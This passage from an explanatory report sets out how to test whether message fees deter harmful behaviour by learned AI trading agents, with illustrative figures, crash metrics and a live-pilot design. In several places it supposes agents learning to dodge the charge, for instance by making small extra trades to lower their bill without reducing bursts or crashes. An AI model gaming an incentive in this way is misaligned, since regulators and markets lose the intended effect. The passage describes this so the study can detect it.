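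The researcher would train at least 20 populations of agents without a charge, then copy each population eight times to test four rules on both frozen and re-adapted agents. The rules should cost the frozen agents the same amount at first. For the trader in the earlier Oslo example, a flat fee of 0.015 per order and the order-to-trade charge both cost 1,500. The minimum resting time should be set so that the frozen agents lose about 1,500 in profit.

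These invented figures show how to read the results for daily messages:

| Rule | Frozen agents | Re-adapted agents |
|:---|---:|---:|
| No charge | 100,000 | 95,000 |
| Flat message fee | 100,000 | 60,000 |

The fee's mechanical effect is zero, as the first column shows. Its full effect is a fall of 35,000 messages, from 95,000 to 60,000. Comparing the re-adapted agents with the original 100,000 would overstate the fall by 5,000, which came from extra training unrelated to the fee.

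Besides total messages, the researcher should record the largest burst of messages, the spread after fees, depth, crashes and the charges paid. Depth matters most just after a large sale, so every version should face the same sudden large sale.

Jacob Leal and Napoletano count a flash crash only if the price recovers within 30 minutes, so a rule that slowed the recovery to 35 minutes would appear to have prevented the crash. Counting every 5% fall in price and recording the recovery time separately avoids this problem. If 5% of sessions crash without a charge, a test would need about 900 sessions per version to have a good chance of detecting a reduction to 2.5%, and more if sessions from the same population tend to crash together.

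Volatility is a poor substitute for these measures. Aldridge (2026) proves in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* that two simple markets can have identical volatility and equally frequent losses even though traders chase price moves in one and trade against them in the other. In an example where this trading moves the price as much as typical news does, falls last 6.3 periods on average in the first market and 1.2 in the second. The researcher should also measure how long falls last and whether one price move predicts the direction of the next. If the traders' effect on the price is only a tenth that of typical news, about 2,700 periods of data are enough to tell the two markets apart with 95% confidence.

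The outcome can depend as much on the mix of strategies agents start with as on the rule. In the same study, learners could follow the trend, trade against it or stay out, and they paid the same fee on trades throughout. When 15% of them began as trend-followers, that share fell to about 1%, but when 40% did, it rose to 98%. The proof covers pools that set prices by a formula, not order books, but the result is still a good reason to test populations that start with different mixes of strategies.

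The following results would count for or against deterrence:

| Result after re-adaptation | Interpretation |
|:---|:---|
| Bursts shrink, depth holds up after large sales, and crashes become rarer without lasting longer | The charge deters harmful behaviour |
| Agents pay much less, but bursts and crashes are unchanged | They have learned to avoid the charge |
| Messages fall, but depth disappears after large sales | The charge deters useful quoting |
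| Messages fall just as much with scrambled bills | The incentive did not cause the fall |
| Agents stop quoting, although a simple hand-written market maker still earns a profit | Training failed, so the test is inconclusive |

The researcher should repeat these measurements while the agents re-adapt, until their behaviour settles, because a charge might work for the first hundred sessions and then fail once the agents learn that small extra trades lower their bill.

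The last stage of the test should remove the charge. Aldridge found that market makers driven out by too much trend-following returned only after it had fallen well below the level at which they left. If a charge has a similar effect, repealing it may not bring the lost quotes back.

### What a live pilot would add

In a simulation, researchers assume that the firm includes the charge in its agent's reward. Only a live pilot can show whether firms do this, cap their agents' messages instead or just pay the charge. A pilot would also include real news, real customers and the unspoken threat of further regulation, which may have made Milan's small charge so effective.

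An exchange or regulator could apply the charge to a random half of a group of similar shares. Every exchange where those shares trade would need to take part, or traders could avoid the charge by trading elsewhere. Firms should be charged separately for each share, because trades in one share could otherwise offset cancellations in another. Firms would also have to label orders from learned agents, since the exchange can't identify those agents from the orders alone.

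A pilot of a year or two would probably include too few crashes for a useful count. Researchers could use it to measure bursts, delays and how quickly depth returns after large trades. They could then check whether the simulation had predicted these correctly before trusting its crash results.

Firms would know that the pilot was temporary. Some might behave unusually well to try to avoid a permanent charge. Others might decide that a few months of fees didn't justify retraining their agents, which would make the pilot another test on frozen agents for those firms. The regulator should ask each firm when it last retrained its agents and whether the training reward included the charge.
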